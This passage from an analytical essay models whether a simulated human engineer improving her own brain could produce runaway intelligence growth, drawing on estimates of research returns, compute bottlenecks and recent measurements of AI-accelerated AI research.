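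The equation supports only part of this. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen in a tenth of the time, but it doesn't change whether growth speeds up or fades. That depends on r, the number of times efficiency (e) doubles whenever total research (s) doubles. Growth runs away if r stays above 1 and fades if it stays below. Hanson in effect predicts that r starts high and soon falls.

Each subjective hour of the emulated engineer's work costs about $8,000, so she would have to become 80 times cheaper to run to compete with a human engineer who earns $100 an hour. A tenth of the world's AI chips could then do about 80,000 years of engineering work a year. Suppose the project had already spent 10,000 researcher-years, and r is 0.5, so that efficiency doubles each time total research quadruples. Efficiency would be about 5 times its starting value after one year, 9 times after two and 13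 times after three. Outsiders would find the first year astonishing, but percentage growth would already be much slower in the second. If r were 1.5, the formula would give infinite efficiency after three months.

These figures favor Shulman's argument, because they assume that 80,000 engineers working for a year achieve as much as one working for 80,000 years. Greater efficiency in this model also adds engineers without making them better. Shulman's takeoff could happen without any engineer editing her own brain, although a workforce that large might well discover how.

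### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies kept increasing their research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved one eighteenth as much as it had in 1971.

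Ideas can get steadily harder to find without preventing runaway growth, as long as researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. In the computing example, chip density doubled about 21 times in 43 years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. By Shulman's measure, r was about 5. If each doubling had also doubled the researchers' output, they would have easily outpaced the rising difficulty. In reality, denser chips didn't make chip designers proportionately more productive, and the designers still needed factories.

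*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's formula for the growth rate of intelligence, which is the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Bostrom calls this resistance recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is eventually linear. In the simple model, this rise in recalcitrance lowers φ from 1 to 0.

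Benthall then asks how a system could improve its predictions, which any intelligent system needs to make. It can calculate more accurately until it makes no errors, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its prior, the set of expectations it holds before seeing any data, without getting data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system trying to improve itself would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

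The point about data is strong in a closed simulation, where the engineer can't collect any from outside. The point about calculation is much weaker. Perfect reasoning is an upper limit, but people are so far below it on most hard problems that the limit gives little reason to doubt the next hundredfold improvement. A chess beginner, for example, can improve a great deal before perfect play becomes a limit. Benthall accepts that the argument isn't decisive.

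### Returns on a larger brain

Yudkowsky took a more optimistic view in a 2013 analysis of how much a mind gains by working to improve its own thinking. He cited human evolution as one piece of evidence. Human brains are roughly three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is far greater. Natural selection did not improve as a search process along the way, and it doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step. If a process of fixed ability could make steady progress, one whose ability rose with each success should speed up.

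This is hard to turn into a value for φ because nobody has a scale that covers both chimpanzees and people. Much of what people can do comes from language and accumulated culture, which a single larger brain would not produce by itself. Evolution also changed how brains were wired as they got larger, so size alone doesn't explain the difference in ability.

A larger brain would also slow the engineer down on fixed hardware. If doubling its size makes her 50 per cent more able but halves her speed, she does only three quarters as much work in each laboratory year. For growth to speed up in laboratory time without more hardware, doubling her brain would have to more than double her ability. Larger gains from better wiring would avoid this problem, since they needn't use more computing.

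### What AI research suggests

AI research is the best place to look for evidence, because researchers have records of how much effort they put in and how much more efficient their software became. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The estimates straddle 1, with very wide ranges. According to the essay, a runaway is hard to rule out, but the measurements of both effort and results have serious problems.

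One difficulty is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model software that improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^q × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is research effort, which combines thinking with computing power for experiments, and θ is a constant. If q is below 1, percentage gains get harder to find as the software improves. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort yields less than double the progress, because researchers get in one another's way. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

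If those researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder, E grows along with A. Growth then runs away if q + λ, which plays the same role as φ, is above 1. If each idea needs a fixed amount of experimenting, extra researchers eventually have nothing to test their ideas on, and growth runs away only if q alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

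To find out which case applies, they looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if thinking can readily replace computing and below 1 if it can't. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research computing alike, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the companies' largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

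The data aren't enough to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. For the engineer, though, counting large experiments seems more appropriate, because a month-long test of an edit needs a complete emulated brain, and every test needs more computing as the brain gets larger.

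With twenty emulations, she can run about 1,200 of these tests a year, however clever she becomes. If 7 per cent of her edits work at first, better judgement can raise her success rate at most about fourteenfold, to 100 per cent. After that, she can improve faster only by finding edits that each help more or tests that take less time.

Some recent figures suggest that AI already speeds up AI research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, mentions self-reported estimates that AI makes people two to four times as productive. The higher figure comes from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also reports that the model increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but METR warns that lines of code are hard to translate into research progress. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it four times faster, the whole job would be only 1.6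 times faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The early part of a runaway would look like this, but so would a good new method combined with more hardware. However, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most systems in which a language model improves itself level off quickly.

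More hardware may even account for some of the progress that researchers attribute to software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more as models get larger, and that better data may matter more than new algorithms. A closed simulation has a fixed host and a fixed library, so the engineer would have neither more hardware nor better data. The same article describes some earlier analyses of a software explosion as too conservative, so this evidence is mixed.

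### What carries over to an emulated brain

The evidence from AI applies best to the program that simulates the engineer's neurons. It is ordinary software that programmers can test quickly, and a faster version lets the same chips run more copies of her. An r of around 1 is a reasonable guess for this kind of work. But the gains would make her faster or more numerous, and they would end when the program had no waste left.

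Her brain may be harder to improve than an AI model. AI developers can train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, while she has to improve a brain that already holds forty years of memories. Developers also choose designs that they can train and modify, but brains were under no evolutionary pressure to be easy for engineers to train or modify. Each edit may also make the next one harder, if later changes have to fit around earlier ones. However, she starts out as a capable general researcher, which no AI system did.

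She would also be working alone, at least at first, whereas AI research has had thousands of workers and a rapidly growing supply of chips. This affects the time constant T as well as φ. Suppose that a thousand researchers could improve her by 8 per cent in the first year, and that research output grows only with the square root of the number of people. One engineer would be about 32 times slower, and T would be about 410 years instead of 13. Even with φ at 1.5, she would need about 820 subjective years, or 164 years of laboratory time, to reach the point where the formula becomes infinite. Copies of her could shorten this, if the laboratory could afford them.

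Nobody has measured r for improving a brain. Drug research may offer the closest evidence, and the fall in approvals per billion dollars is discouraging. But some of that fall reflects stricter safety rules and the cost of human trials, and research on an emulation could avoid much of both.

The laboratory could measure φ directly by timing successive doublings of the engineer's ability on her own clock, with her hardware fixed and no outside help. With the 13-year time constant, if φ is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 11 years and the second takes 15. If φ is 1, each takes 9 years. If φ is 1.5, the first takes nearly 8 years and the second a little over 5. A faster second doubling would be the first real evidence of runaway growth in an emulated mind, though it wouldn't guarantee that the third would be faster still.
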